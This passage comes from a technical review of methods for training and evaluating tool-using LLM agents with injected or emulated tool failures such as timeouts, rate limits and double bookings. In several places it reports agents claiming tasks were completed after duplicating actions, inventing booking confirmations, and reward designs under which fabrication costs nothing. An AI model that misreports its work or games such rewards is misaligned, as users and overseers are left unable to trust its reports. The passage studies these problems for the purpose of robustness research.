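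None of these experiments used tool replies. A booking call gives the emulator more information than a coin flip does, so the failures it writes might be more varied. They might also cluster on calls that look odd, such as a booking for an unusual date, and the agent would then learn to associate outages with odd requests.

Using code to choose at random which calls fail avoids the difficulty entirely. Xiao and colleagues reduced Llama's average error from about 20 points to 6 by giving the model a candidate outcome and asking whether to accept it, but a program that can supply the candidate can just as easily make the random choice itself.

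### Google's ordered list of injections

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a set of software for building and testing agents, runs its failure rules before the emulator. According to ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations*, the developer writes an ordered list of injections for each tool. When the agent calls the tool, the simulator handles the call as follows:

1. It checks whether the call contains the arguments that the first injection requires, if any.
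2. If it does, the simulator makes a random draw using the injection's probability. A fixed seed makes the draw repeatable.
3. If the draw comes up, the agent receives the stored error or reply, after a delay of up to 120 seconds if the developer wants one.
4. Otherwise the simulator tries the next injection on the list.
5. If no injection applies, a language model writes the reply from the tool's description and a record of what the agent has created so far.

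For a hotel service, one injection could always report that a particular hotel is full, and the next could return an "unavailable" error for 20% of all other calls. The order of the injections affects their rates. If two injections match every call and each has a probability of 20%, the second fires on only 16% of calls, because the first has already answered 20% of them.

Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation* describes a similar product that has no list of injections. A language model writes every reply in a format that the developer defines. In the documentation's heating example, the status field defaults to "success". A developer could mention a fault in the free-text description of the starting conditions, but the timing of the fault would then depend on the emulator, so this approach would have all the problems of prompted failure.

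ADK's settings give exact control over single errors, but those errors don't depend on earlier ones, so the settings can't keep a service down for exactly three calls. An injected timeout also reaches the agent before the emulator has created anything, so a hotel booking is never made and the agent can safely repeat the call. ADK is meant for testing, but an agent that always repeats a booking after a timeout would look perfectly reliable in such a test.

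### Bench2Robust: deciding in advance how the agent can recover

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, add a decision that ADK's list lacks. Before each attempt, their program chooses whether the agent can recover and what it would have to do. If failures are purely random, an agent that retries everything looks skilful whenever they happen to clear, and a sensible agent looks bad when they don't. Chen and colleagues work at Amazon and injected failures into the executable tools of existing benchmarks, but the same algorithm could control an emulator. It has three scenarios:

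- **Retry:** all the necessary tools stay available, and failures are temporary.
- **Switch:** the program blocks one of two equivalent tools for the whole attempt, so the agent has to use the other.
- **Stop:** the program blocks every route to a solution, so the agent should hand the task to a person.

The program then processes each tool call in order:

1. If the tool is blocked, the agent gets a message to that effect and the tool doesn't run.
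2. If the attempt has already had five random failures, or this tool has had two in a row, the tool runs normally.
3. Otherwise the program makes a random draw, with a 60% chance of no failure, 26% of a visible error and 14% of a silent failure.
4. For a visible error, such as a timeout or refused login, the agent gets the message and the tool doesn't run, so the stored data stay the same.
5. For a silent failure, the tool runs, and the program then empties important fields in the reply, replaces a status with an older one, or changes a value by 10% to 25%.

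Blocked calls don't count towards the limit of five. Without the limits, a run of bad luck could make a "retry" task practically impossible. Chen and colleagues chose the 40% failure rate as a severe stress test, not as an estimate for real services.

#### Results

Across seven models and ten sets of tasks, failures lowered 69 of 70 scores, by up to 46.7 percentage points. Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on 937 retail tasks with a variant of GRPO. Each group had 16 rollouts, eight with failures and eight without. Training began with only the retry scenario, then added tasks that required a switch, and finally tasks with no solution.

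They also wrote a guide called Bayesian Tool Memory for the agent's prompt. It lists how often earlier attempts recovered from each error on each tool, names alternative tools, and gives rules such as retrying at least once. The agent had this guide throughout training. The table shows the share of 402 new retail tasks that each version completed.

| Agent | No failures | Failures, original tools | Failures, with extra alternative tools |
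|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| With the guide | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| After training, without the guide | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| After training, with the guide | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Training alone recovered 6 of the 44 points lost to failures with the original tools, without lowering clean accuracy. The guide recovered 17 points without any training. Part of that advantage may not carry over to real use, because the program updated the guide's figures with the benchmark's result after every task, and a deployed agent rarely gets such feedback. But in a separate comparison that included the training tasks, a guide with fixed figures raised the score from 23.2% to 37.8%.

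At a milder failure rate of 5%, the trained agent with the guide still completed more tasks than the original model, 62.2% against 53.2%. Without the guide, the gains on other benchmarks were small: 2.7 points on airline tasks, 1.5 on BFCL, and no gain distinguishable from chance on telecom tasks. Each trained model comes from a single training run.

#### What a timeout does in Bench2Robust

In *BENCH2ROBUST*, a call that times out never takes effect, so the agent can repeat it without creating a duplicate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. It matters because they instruct the agent in their guide to retry at least once after a failure. Looking up an order before retrying gains the agent nothing and may lower its reward, which falls by 2% for each turn after the twelfth.

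### A booking that times out

A developer can include the risk of a double booking by drawing the booking's outcome separately from the error message. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) does this in Limbo, a sandbox of six simulated services that can return the same timeout for different outcomes. The steps below adapt the idea to an emulated hotel service with two double rooms free on the traveller's dates.

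1. The agent calls `create_booking`. The code checks that the call is valid, then draws a timeout.
2. The code draws what happened to the booking. In this attempt, the hotel made the booking before the connection failed, so the code stores booking 4471 and reduces the number of free rooms to one. In other attempts, the hotel never makes the booking, or makes it 90 seconds later.
3. The emulator receives the call, examples of the service's error format, and an instruction to write a timeout. It doesn't receive booking 4471, because it might hint at it in the message.
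4. If the agent looks up its bookings, the code finds 4471 and the emulator only puts the record into the service's format. A new search shows one free room.
5. If the agent sends the booking again, the code creates a second one, unless both calls carry the same idempotency key.
6. At the end, the code lets any delayed booking go through, counts the bookings, and compares them with what the agent told the traveller.

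The number of bookings at the end depends on both the agent's choice and the hidden outcome:

| What the agent does after the timeout | Booking never made | Booking already made | Booking made later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the call again at once | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Looks it up at once and resends only if nothing is there | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Resends with the original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives up without checking | 0 | 1 | 1 |

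*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) uses a similar table to score a single decision against every outcome that fits what the agent saw. An unprotected retry counts as unjustified even if it produces exactly one booking. This removes luck from the score, but the developer must tell the agent what the service guarantees.

#### How a careless score rewards a double booking

Suppose the score depends only on whether the traveller has a room for the right nights. An agent that immediately resends the call then scores 1 in every column of the table. An agent that looks first also gets the traveller a room, but if the extra call lowers the score by 0.05, it scores 0.95, so training would favour the agent that risks a double booking.

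Now suppose the score requires exactly one booking, and the hotel had already made the booking in half of the timeouts, with no delayed bookings. Resending at once scores 0.5 on average, while checking for an existing booking first still scores 0.95. Checking first scores higher whenever the hotel has already made the booking in more than 5% of timeouts. If requests that time out never take effect in the simulator, as in *BENCH2ROBUST*, that share is zero, and a score based on the number of bookings can't teach the agent to check first.

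Li points out that earlier work on recovery scored agents by task success, so a duplicate didn't lower their scores. Mansoor and colleagues also warn that an agent can reach the right outcome in an unsafe way. Limbo counts a duplicate even if the agent later cancels it, because a customer who gets a refund was still charged twice. Duplicates have to be counted separately from the agent's own report, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the attempts in which they had duplicated something.

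Delayed bookings are harder to score fairly. When only the confirmation was lost, six leading models in Limbo duplicated the action in 0.5% of attempts. When the original request was still on its way, they did so in 56%, typically because they checked for the booking, found nothing and sent the request again. Li proves that checking can't solve this problem if the delay has no known limit. An agent that always completes the task when a request is lost must eventually resend it, but if the original was only delayed, it can arrive later and create a duplicate.

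A developer who includes delayed bookings should therefore give the agent another safe option, such as an idempotency key or credit for reporting that the outcome is uncertain. The duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% when Li added support for idempotency keys to every action that needed it.

### Choosing which failures to inject

If the failure rate applies to each call, long tasks are more likely to contain a failure than short ones. At 10% per call, 41% of five-call tasks contain at least one failure, compared with 88% of twenty-call tasks. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* uses per-call rates from 0% to 50%, with shared seeds to compare methods under matched conditions.

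The failure rate also has to suit the way attempts are scored. *ASTRA* (2026) makes 20% of emulated calls fail while it collects examples for fine-tuning. But its quality score is the average of seven parts, one of which is the share of tool calls that succeeded. An attempt in which one call in five fails therefore loses about 0.03 points out of 1, however well the agent recovers. The penalty is small, but a developer who kept only the highest-scoring attempts would tend to discard the recoveries that the failures were meant to produce.

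An emulator can draw timeouts and rate limits at random, but silent failures need stored data. A message that a hotel is full should also follow from the stored data, or the agent may look again and find free rooms.

How long a failure persists should depend on its type. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, a randomly drawn login error will usually be gone on the next call, which could teach an agent to keep trying after a service has refused it access. The limit of two failures in a row also means that the third call to any unblocked tool always gets through, which is not guaranteed with a live service. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, by contrast, a malformed reply has the same corruption on every retry, so the agent has to find another approach.

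The position of a failure in the task also matters. Zhou and colleagues always replaced the reply to the first call, and an agent trained only on such cases might learn to check for failures only at the start. Li attaches each fault to a particular action, such as the second of three charges. If the agent's call is invalid, the service rejects it as usual, and Limbo applies the fault to the next valid call instead.

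A failure can also come before or after the tool runs. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) presents MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and inserts explicit errors into the server's response. A booking could therefore already exist when the agent reads the error, whereas the same message in Bench2Robust would mean that no booking exists.

Error messages with fixed wording are easy to produce and repeatable, but an agent may learn to recognize the wording rather than the situation. Zhou and colleagues used the same sentence about a per-minute rate limit for every tool. An emulator can vary the wording, but it may give the agent help that a real tool couldn't. A real hotel service, for example, can reject an unknown room type, but it has no record of which room the traveller wanted. In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions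 in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026), a language model compares the agent's wrong call with the correct one and writes a hint, which becomes the error message. The error writer in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* also sees the correct answer.

Small differences in wording can change what an agent does. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid idempotency key and an invalid one after a timeout. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

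Finally, the developer has to record whether the task can still be completed after the failure, because the right ending depends on it. If every hotel in town is full, the agent should make no booking and say so, but if another hotel has rooms, an agent that does this has given up too soon. Chen and colleagues trained on unsolvable tasks but gave no reward for stopping correctly, partly because they feared that such a reward would teach the agent to stop early. A scorer that uses the developer's record can reduce that risk by rewarding the agent for stopping only when no solution remains.

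## Training experiments in which a language model writes the tool responses

Agents trained on emulated tool responses get better at using executable tools, even if the emulator never returns a timeout or an outage. Emulated error messages also help agents recover from their own bad calls. No published study seems to have tested directly whether practice on emulated service faults prepares an agent for real ones.

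### Training without deliberate faults

Simia is the main evidence against the claim that success bias ruins training. Li and colleagues used emulated replies for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For the fine-tuning data, GPT-5 or o4-mini read one recorded attempt as an example and wrote a complete new one, including the user's messages, the agent's calls and the tools' replies. This expanded about 5,000 recorded airline and retail conversations into 90,000, and 76 office tasks into 30,000.

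The selection of examples favoured success. A model discarded any recorded attempt that had not completed its task, which would remove attempts that ended in an honest report of failure, though a completed attempt may still contain an error and a recovery. The prompt for office tasks also asks for error prevention, such as listing a folder's contents before any file operation, which is useful but keeps errors out of the examples.

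The table shows average scores on two benchmarks with executable tools, τ²-bench (airline and retail tasks only) and OfficeBench, which tests work across programs such as Word, Excel and a calendar.

| Test and model | Before training | Fine-tuned on recorded attempts | Fine-tuned on emulated attempts | After reinforcement learning too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 | 30.4 | 40.1 | 42.8 |
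| τ²-bench, Qwen3-8B | 23.8 | 35.7 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen2.5-32B | 36.9 | – | 58.9 | – |
| OfficeBench, Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 25.9 | 42.6 | 49.6 |

The emulated attempts did better largely because there were many more of them. With equal numbers of examples, they worked about as well as the recorded ones on OfficeBench and better on τ²-bench.

During reinforcement learning, o4-mini wrote the tool replies and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Li and colleagues repeated this stage on OfficeBench with the real office environment. The agent trained with o4-mini's replies completed 64.7% of the two-program tasks, compared with 60.8% for the agent trained in the real environment. On three-program tasks, the figures were 34.5% and 28.6%. These percentages imply only 51 two-program tasks and 55 three-program tasks, so the lead is two or three tasks on each test.

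Li and colleagues think this lead comes from the emulator's error messages. In their example, the real environment returns a short, fixed failure message, while the emulator's message includes the reason, that a meeting overlaps with a lunch break, and the agent then picks another time. So this emulator did return failures, and its error messages were more helpful than the real ones.

However, the only errors its prompts cover are call errors. Under the office prompt, the emulator should reject any action that isn't on the list of valid ones and write realistic results for the rest. The prompt also has a slot for the task's stored data, which may be where the emulator got the lunch break from. Under the airline and retail prompt, the emulator should return an error if a call is badly formed. Otherwise it should reuse a matching result from the recorded conversation or, if there is none, make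 up a reasonable one. An agent that looked up a nonexistent reservation would probably receive an invented one. Neither prompt mentions timeouts, outages or rate limits.

Li and colleagues didn't add service faults to any of their tests either. The benchmarks' tools return call errors, but there is no separate score for tasks in which a call failed. Li and colleagues use "robustness" to mean success on every one of up to three attempts at the same task. As the number of attempts increases, the 32-billion-parameter model's score falls from 56% to 46% on airline tasks and from 62% to 39% on retail tasks. This measures how consistent the agent is rather than how well it copes with a broken tool.

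Gains of more than 20 points on τ²-bench are strong evidence that an agent can learn a lot from an emulator with these prompts. They don't show whether the agent learns to handle failures that the emulator may leave out. An agent could make all of these gains and still book a second room after a timeout.

### Practising recovery from call errors

The training method in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* uses an emulator to write nothing but error messages. The agent practises on 630 decision points, taken from conversations that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in advance. Each has a known correct call, so a program can score the agent's call without running a tool. Training then works as follows:

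1. The agent writes eight versions of the next step. The program scores them, and an ordinary GRPO update follows.
2. The program picks out every call that has the wrong format or doesn't fully match the correct one. A hotel booking with the right tool and three of four arguments right would get 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875 for correctness, so it would count as a failed call.
3. Fixed code writes the message for a format error. For any other mistake, a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters compares the failed call with the correct one and writes an error of one or two sentences.
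4. The program adds the failed call and the error to the conversation and stores the result.
5. When enough of these conversations have built up, the agent continues each of the newest ones several times, and GRPO compares the new attempts with one another.

The program uses the newest mistakes first because the agent's mistakes change as it improves.

Each call is compared with a single correct one, but a different call may be equally valid. The emulator's prompt covers this case, yet it instructs the emulator to report missing validation. Some of the errors are therefore likely to be invented refusals, like those that Liu and colleagues found in *EnvSimBench*.

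#### Does the wording of the error matter?

The developers compared plain GRPO with two versions of their method. In one, every failed call returned the same instruction to check the format, function name and arguments. In the other, the emulator described the specific mistake. The table shows accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, which use executable tools.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
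|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 17.12% | 36.38% | 42.75% |
| New attempts after a generic error | 17.75% | 37.25% | 44.00% |
| New attempts after emulated feedback | 20.38% | 40.87% | 46.75% |

The scores are consistent with a test of 800 tasks. If that is the test size, the generic error added 5, 7 and 10 solved tasks over plain GRPO, and any one of those gains could be chance. Emulated feedback produced much more convincing gains of 26, 36 and 32 tasks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the message's content, so an emulator that rejects bad calls with a stock phrase would lose much of it.

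The full method still outperformed plain GRPO when both used the same number of updates, so extra training doesn't explain the result. With 432 updates, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 46.75% with the full method and 41.75% with plain GRPO. With 312 updates, the scores were 46.12% and 43.75%.

The skill also carried over to other executable tools. On five sets of tasks from τ²-bench and its predecessor τ-bench, the 8-billion-parameter model beat plain GRPO by between 2.5 and 12.2 points. Another variant of GRPO, which used no emulated errors, scored higher still on two of the five sets.

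#### Does the feedback give away the answer?

The emulator is given the correct call, so its messages could reveal that call to the agent. Two people checked 100 of the messages and judged that 96% did not reveal it. They agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also rated the messages for this kind of leak, and its scores averaged 4.88 out of 5 for familiar tools and 4.83 for unfamiliar ones. It isn't an independent judge, because it wrote the emulator's training examples.

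The standard also seems generous. One of the developers' examples of an acceptable message gives the agent the correct value, "OPEN", for a status argument. The agent may have learned partly from hints that real tools never give. Such hints can't have directly inflated the test scores, though, because the benchmark's own code writes the errors during testing.

#### Errors that call for the same call again

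Every error in this training follows a call that the program marked as wrong, so the right response is always to write a different call. After a rate limit, however, the right response is usually to wait and send the same call again. An agent trained only on call errors might learn to change its arguments after any failure, and none of the reported tests would reveal this. After a rate limit, such an agent could book the wrong hotel.

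One example is more hopeful. An agent had to search a file that it had moved earlier, and its first attempt failed. After training with plain GRPO, the agent guessed another location and then invented an argument that the tool didn't have. After training with the full method, it looked up where the file was. Looking up a booking after a timeout is much the same behaviour, but this is a single example that the developers picked.

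### Adding rate limits and network failures

In ParaAgent, Yue and colleagues added service faults through the layer of fixed rules that checks each call. If a call passes, the reply comes from a store of earlier replies or from a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters. That model's prompt also lists network and permission errors among the types it may return, with no instructions on when to use them.

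Yue and colleagues report injecting faults at a rate of 5% in the demonstrations they used for supervised fine-tuning. The average demonstration has 3.54 tool calls, so if the rate applies separately to each call, about 17% of the demonstrations, or roughly 1,800 of 10,906, contain an injected fault. They say the reinforcement learning environment includes the same rules but give no rate for that stage.

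The simulator saves the model's replies and reuses them for matching calls, which could interfere with practice in retrying. If it also saves a network error that the model wrote, the same call will keep failing even though the error should be temporary.

#### An honest failure earns the lowest score

The reward gives the agent little reason to report a failure honestly. A language model judges whether the answer is complete, whether it is faithful to the tool responses, and whether those responses contain enough evidence. An answer that passes all three checks scores 1.5. An honest report that the tools failed scores −0.5, the lowest possible reward, because it is neither complete nor backed by enough evidence.

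If the booking tool stays down for the whole attempt, an invented confirmation also earns −0.5 when the judge catches it, so the agent loses nothing by inventing one. If the judge mistakes it for a complete and faithful answer, the agent receives 0.5. Such mistakes are possible, since the judge agreed with human labels on faithfulness in 83 of 100 checked attempts.

This reward is defensible when every task can be completed, which the judge's instructions assume. If faults clear on a retry, an agent that stops after the first one has given up too soon and should get no reward. The reward does harm only when a fault persists and the agent has no other tool to use.

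#### No test of the faults themselves

Yue and colleagues measured how much each training stage and several parts of the reward contributed, but they didn't train a version without injected faults, so ParaAgent's good results can't show whether the faults helped, hurt or made no difference.

The tests would be poorly suited to answering that question anyway. Yue and colleagues report no injected faults, and they used the 765 ToolBench tasks that StableToolBench kept. If they also ran the tasks through StableToolBench's server, it would have replaced any outage with an emulated success.

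### Unhelpful replies, tested on a live service

In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer questions with an emulated search engine, then tested them on real Google searches. To build the emulator, they collected real search results, had a language model label each document by whether it contained enough information to answer the query, and fine-tuned a model on both types. One word in the prompt, "useful" or "noisy", determines which type the emulator writes.

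The chance of noisy results rises during training:

p = p_start + (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3 × (p_end − p_start)

Here *i* is the current training step and *m* is the total number of steps. If the chance rose from 0% to 50%, it would be about 17% halfway through training and 30% three-quarters of the way through. The agent therefore learns the basic task before it sees most of the bad results.

Agents trained with a 7-billion-parameter emulator did about as well as agents trained on a real search engine, and those trained with a 14-billion-parameter emulator did better. This is good evidence that emulated replies, including deliberately poor ones, can prepare an agent for a live service. But the comparison changes both the source of the search results and the schedule of noise, so it doesn't show how much the noise contributed.

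A noisy document is also a mild failure, like a search result that doesn't answer the query. A false booking confirmation would be worse, because it would mislead the agent about what it had done. The prompt always asks for five documents, so the agent never practices handling an empty list, a timeout or a rate limit.

### Matching the difficulty to the agent

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, trained a simulator to keep its tasks at the right level for the agent. The simulator writes the tasks and their expected answers, and doesn't emulate the tools' replies. It earns the most when the agent succeeds half the time:

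reward = exp(−β × (success rate − 0.5)²)

The number *β* sets how quickly the reward falls as the success rate moves away from 50%. Guo and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the strength of the agent's learning signal is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of success. That product is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%.

The 7-billion-parameter agent's average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6. It did 12.3% better than an agent trained with the same simulator without the reward for difficulty, so the adjustment itself seems to matter. These results provide little evidence about recovery, because Guo and colleagues scored the steps or turns separately for both BFCL and ALFWorld, a test of household tasks. The agent therefore didn't have to deal with the consequences of its own failed calls.

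A developer could use the same idea to set the rate of injected faults, but the success rate alone would be a poor guide. A simulator could produce a 50% success rate by making half of a set of easy tasks impossible, which would teach the agent nothing about recovery.

#### Raising the fault rate as the agent improves

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by comparing attempts at the same task with and without disturbances. Their tools are executable, but a language model alters some of the replies by turning them into errors, cutting them short, adding false information or padding them with irrelevant detail. Some simulated users are also vague, inconsistent or long-winded. When the success rate with disturbances comes within five points of the rate without them, the program makes the disturbances harder and more common.

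At most half of the 64 attempts at each task contain disturbances, and the program calculates advantages separately for the two halves. Otherwise an attempt could get a low advantage just because its tools were worse. The table gives the average success rate of Qwen3-8B on food-delivery tasks.

| Training | Test with disturbances | Test without them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Reinforcement learning without disturbances | 16.00% | 21.25% |
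| Disturbances in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Disturbances in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Disturbances in some attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

Ordinary training helped much less when the test included disturbances. Training with disturbances recovered most of that lost improvement without lowering accuracy on tests that had none. Disturbing every attempt removed nearly all the benefit of training. Across six sets of tasks and two model sizes, the full method beat ordinary training by 1.25 to 7 points on tests with disturbances and by 0.5 to 3 points on tests without them.

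The gain may be smaller with real failures because the disturbances in the test, AgentNoiseBench, closely resemble those used in training. Several of the same researchers built the test. The experiment also combines difficult users with faulty tools, so the tool faults may account for only part of the gain.

The trained agent made fewer tool calls on disturbed retail tasks, an average of 11.4 compared with 13.7 after ordinary training. Chen and colleagues interpret this as less redundant work, but the agent could also be checking its results less often. The averages are consistent with either explanation.

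### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to train the same agent in the same emulator with and without injected service faults, then test both versions on failures that nobody injected. Two experiments each lack part of this design. *BENCH2ROBUST*, by Chen and colleagues on a separate team at Amazon, tests its agent on injected failures but compares it only with the untrained model, so ordinary practice on the tasks might explain some of the gain. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* compares training at several failure rates, from 0% to 10%, but reports test scores only with working tools.

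A full comparison would need four copies of one agent, trained on the same tasks for the same number of updates. Two would use an emulator, one with timeouts, rate limits and outages drawn by code and one without. The other two would use executable versions of the same tools, again with and without those faults. Each pairing answers a different question:

| Agents compared | Question |
|---|---|
| Emulator with faults and emulator without | Does practice on injected faults help with real ones? |
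| Emulator without faults and executable tools without faults | How much harm does success bias do by itself? |
| Emulator with faults and executable tools with faults | Does success bias still matter once the agent has practised on faults? |

All four would need the same check on the final result, by a program with access to the true state of the bookings. Otherwise the researcher couldn't tell whether poor performance came from a bad reward or from a lack of practice.

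The test takes the most work. To distinguish reliably between recovery rates of 20% and 30%, a researcher would need nearly 300 failures for each agent. If 5–6% of bookings fail, as Expedia Group tells its partners to expect, each agent would have to make 5,000 to 6,000 bookings, and more if the researcher repeats the training to measure variation between runs. Replaying recorded failures would take less work, but a recording has no response to an action that wasn't recorded, such as looking up the booking after a timeout. A practical compromise would be to have an executable tool reproduce the timing and wording of recorded failures, using services that played no part in training.

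## Training experiments with failures added to executable or recorded tools

Agents that practise on injected failures usually handle failures better afterwards. In most of the published experiments, though, the developers also changed something else, such as giving the agent recovery advice, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the failures themselves. The experiments below start from executable tools or recorded tasks instead of an emulator, and bear on success bias only indirectly. They are still a useful guide to what an agent might learn from failures added to an emulator, and to the possible drawbacks.

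### Recovery practice and recovery advice

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, built more than 50,000 training examples from the recorded tasks in ToolBench, 80% of which contain a failure and a recovery. They made the failure examples as follows:

1. A program finds or injects a tool error, such as a timeout, a refused login or a truncated reply, and cuts off the rest of the attempt.
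2. GPT-5 reads the task, the tools, the error and a dictionary of more than 50 failures with suggested remedies. It then writes a continuation in which the agent retries, changes its call, switches tools, or stops and explains why.
3. Each corrective step carries a "Recovery" label, and fine-tuning gives extra weight to the text after the label.

PALADIN is a borderline case for this section, because GPT-5 also simulated tool use while the researchers built the examples.

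The finished agent also gets help when a tool fails. A program finds the most similar error in a bank of about 55 examples and gives the agent the matching remedy. Vuddanti and colleagues tested the agents with and without this advice. The table gives the recovery rate, which is the share of failures the agents recovered from.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on successes only | CRITIC | PALADIN, no advice | PALADIN |
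|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 63.4% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

The 57% and 66% gains that Vuddanti and colleagues describe as relative improvements for Gemma are differences in percentage points. Gemma's recovery rate was nearly three times as high as it was after training on successes, and nearly four times as high as it was with no training.

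Much of that gain came from the advice. In the CRITIC comparison, the agent has no recovery training, but a second model looks for errors and picks a remedy from a prepared list. This setup beat PALADIN run without advice on all four models. For Llama, training on recoveries without advice worked no better than training on successes alone. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, too, the written guide recovered more of the lost score than the training did.

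A second measure counts fabricated successes. Vuddanti and colleagues call it the catastrophic success rate, although a higher score is better:

catastrophic success rate = 1 − (fabricated successes / failures)

By this measure, the untrained Llama fabricated a success after 82% of failures and the full PALADIN version after 19%. But the version trained only on successes also fabricated far less often, at 35%, and the other three models showed the same pattern. This does not fit a simple theory that training on successes teaches an agent to claim success. The untrained models may have been poor at using the tools in general, and any practice may have helped.

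These results call for considerable caution because GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools in the test and graded the answers, following guidelines that listed the expected remedies. An agent trained to imitate GPT-5's recoveries would naturally do well with such a grader. In Gurram's experiment, a panel of judges missed most of a large rise in errors, which is another reason not to rely on a language model's scores alone.

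The evidence on unfamiliar errors is also weak. Vuddanti and colleagues report that the agents handled errors missing from the dictionary, but the recovery rates they give for that test match those in their main results to the decimal.

### Better recovery without any failed replies

Robotics developers often train robots in a simulator that varies friction, weights and textures between attempts, hoping that real-world conditions will fall within the range the robot has already met. Zhou and colleagues applied this technique, called domain randomization, to tool use in a training recipe named ToolRL-DR.

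Their benchmark, AgentRobustBench, contains 22 kinds of disturbance in four groups. The table shows how much accuracy the 21 tested models typically lost.

| Group | Example | Kinds | Loss of accuracy | Used to train ToolRL-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Typos in the user's request | 4 | Under 5 points | Yes |
| Extra tools | A second tool with the same name but the wrong arguments | 6 | 10–20 points for most models | Yes |
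| Misleading labels | A tool whose name suggests that it is cheap, although its description gives a higher price | 6 | About 40 points | Yes |
| Runtime errors | A timeout in place of the first reply | 6 | About 30 points | No |

Each of ToolRL's fixed examples has a request, a list of tools and a correct call but no live tool replies, so Zhou and colleagues could not add timeouts. They replaced ToolRL's 4,000 clean examples with 3,984 altered ones, spread over the other 16 kinds of disturbance, and left the training code unchanged. They also made a version with about half clean and half altered examples. All the agents in the next table use Qwen2.5-3B.

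| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after a runtime error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 points |
| Clean | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 points |
| Half clean, half altered | 65.8% | 42.6% | 23.2 points |
| All altered | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 points |

Training on the fully altered examples reduced the loss to 23.1 points, about 27% less than the 31.5 points after clean training. The agent failed 702 of the tests with a runtime error, compared with 808 after clean training. But clean training had increased the loss, and the altered examples only brought it back to about the untrained model's level. Accuracy after an error was about 4 points higher than the untrained model's.

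This result complicates the claim that an agent must see each kind of failure in training. Under the sampling argument, recovery should improve little if tools never fail. But this agent trained without any failed replies, and its accuracy after an error was still almost 9 points higher than with clean training. A developer may be able to prevent some of the harm from a too-reliable emulator by varying other parts of the task.

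Persistence seems to be what carried over. The agent made no further call in 380 of its failures after clean training, but in only 240 after training on altered examples. Failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to 462. Zhou and colleagues likewise conclude that the agent had become more inclined to retry.

The test rewards only making the correct call again, so an agent that ignored every error and repeated its first call would lose no accuracy. We can't tell from the result whether an agent would also learn to look up a booking after a timeout, stop after a permission denial or notice missing rows in a list.

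Zhou and colleagues also found that training on a disturbance directly works better than training on other disturbances, where they could compare the two. After clean training, the agent chose correctly in 18.8% of tests with misleading labels. Training on altered wording and extra tools raised this to 23.0%, and a training set of the same size that also contained misleading labels raised it to 30.3%. Training on other disturbances therefore provided a little over a third of the benefit. The same comparison can't be made for runtime errors, because none of the training sets contained any.

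### Separating the failures from the rest of the training

Agent-Reflex combines injected failures with a large amount of other help. Dong and colleagues, who collected the log of 24,510 tool errors described earlier, trained Qwen3-8B in several steps:

1. They built 557 executable environments modelled on popular MCP servers, with 60 tasks each. Every tool reply had a 20% chance of being replaced by an error. The program chose among the log's eight error families with equal probability, so the agent would meet the rare ones too.
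2. Nine language models attempted the tasks. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote 1,170 recovery rules.
3. Qwen3-8B tried failed tasks again, sometimes from just before the mistake and sometimes from the beginning, with a rule in its prompt. In other attempts, a simulated user gave the rule as a correction. Successful attempts became fine-tuning data, and the developers removed the rule from the prompt.
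4. In reinforcement learning, two of every eight rollouts contained injected errors. Training also favoured choices that the model would have found more likely with the rule in view.

Under one of these rules, for a hotel booking server, an agent should read the booking record back and treat a payment link as the start of a payment, not as proof that the traveller has paid. An agent could learn from this rule to check its bookings even if no tool ever failed.

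Dong and colleagues tested the result on AgentNoiseBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues that disturbs either the tools or the user. The overall score is an average over both kinds of disturbance on τ²-bench and VitaBench, which has tasks such as food delivery and travel. EnvScaler, in the middle row, is an earlier method that trains in executable environments without injected failures.

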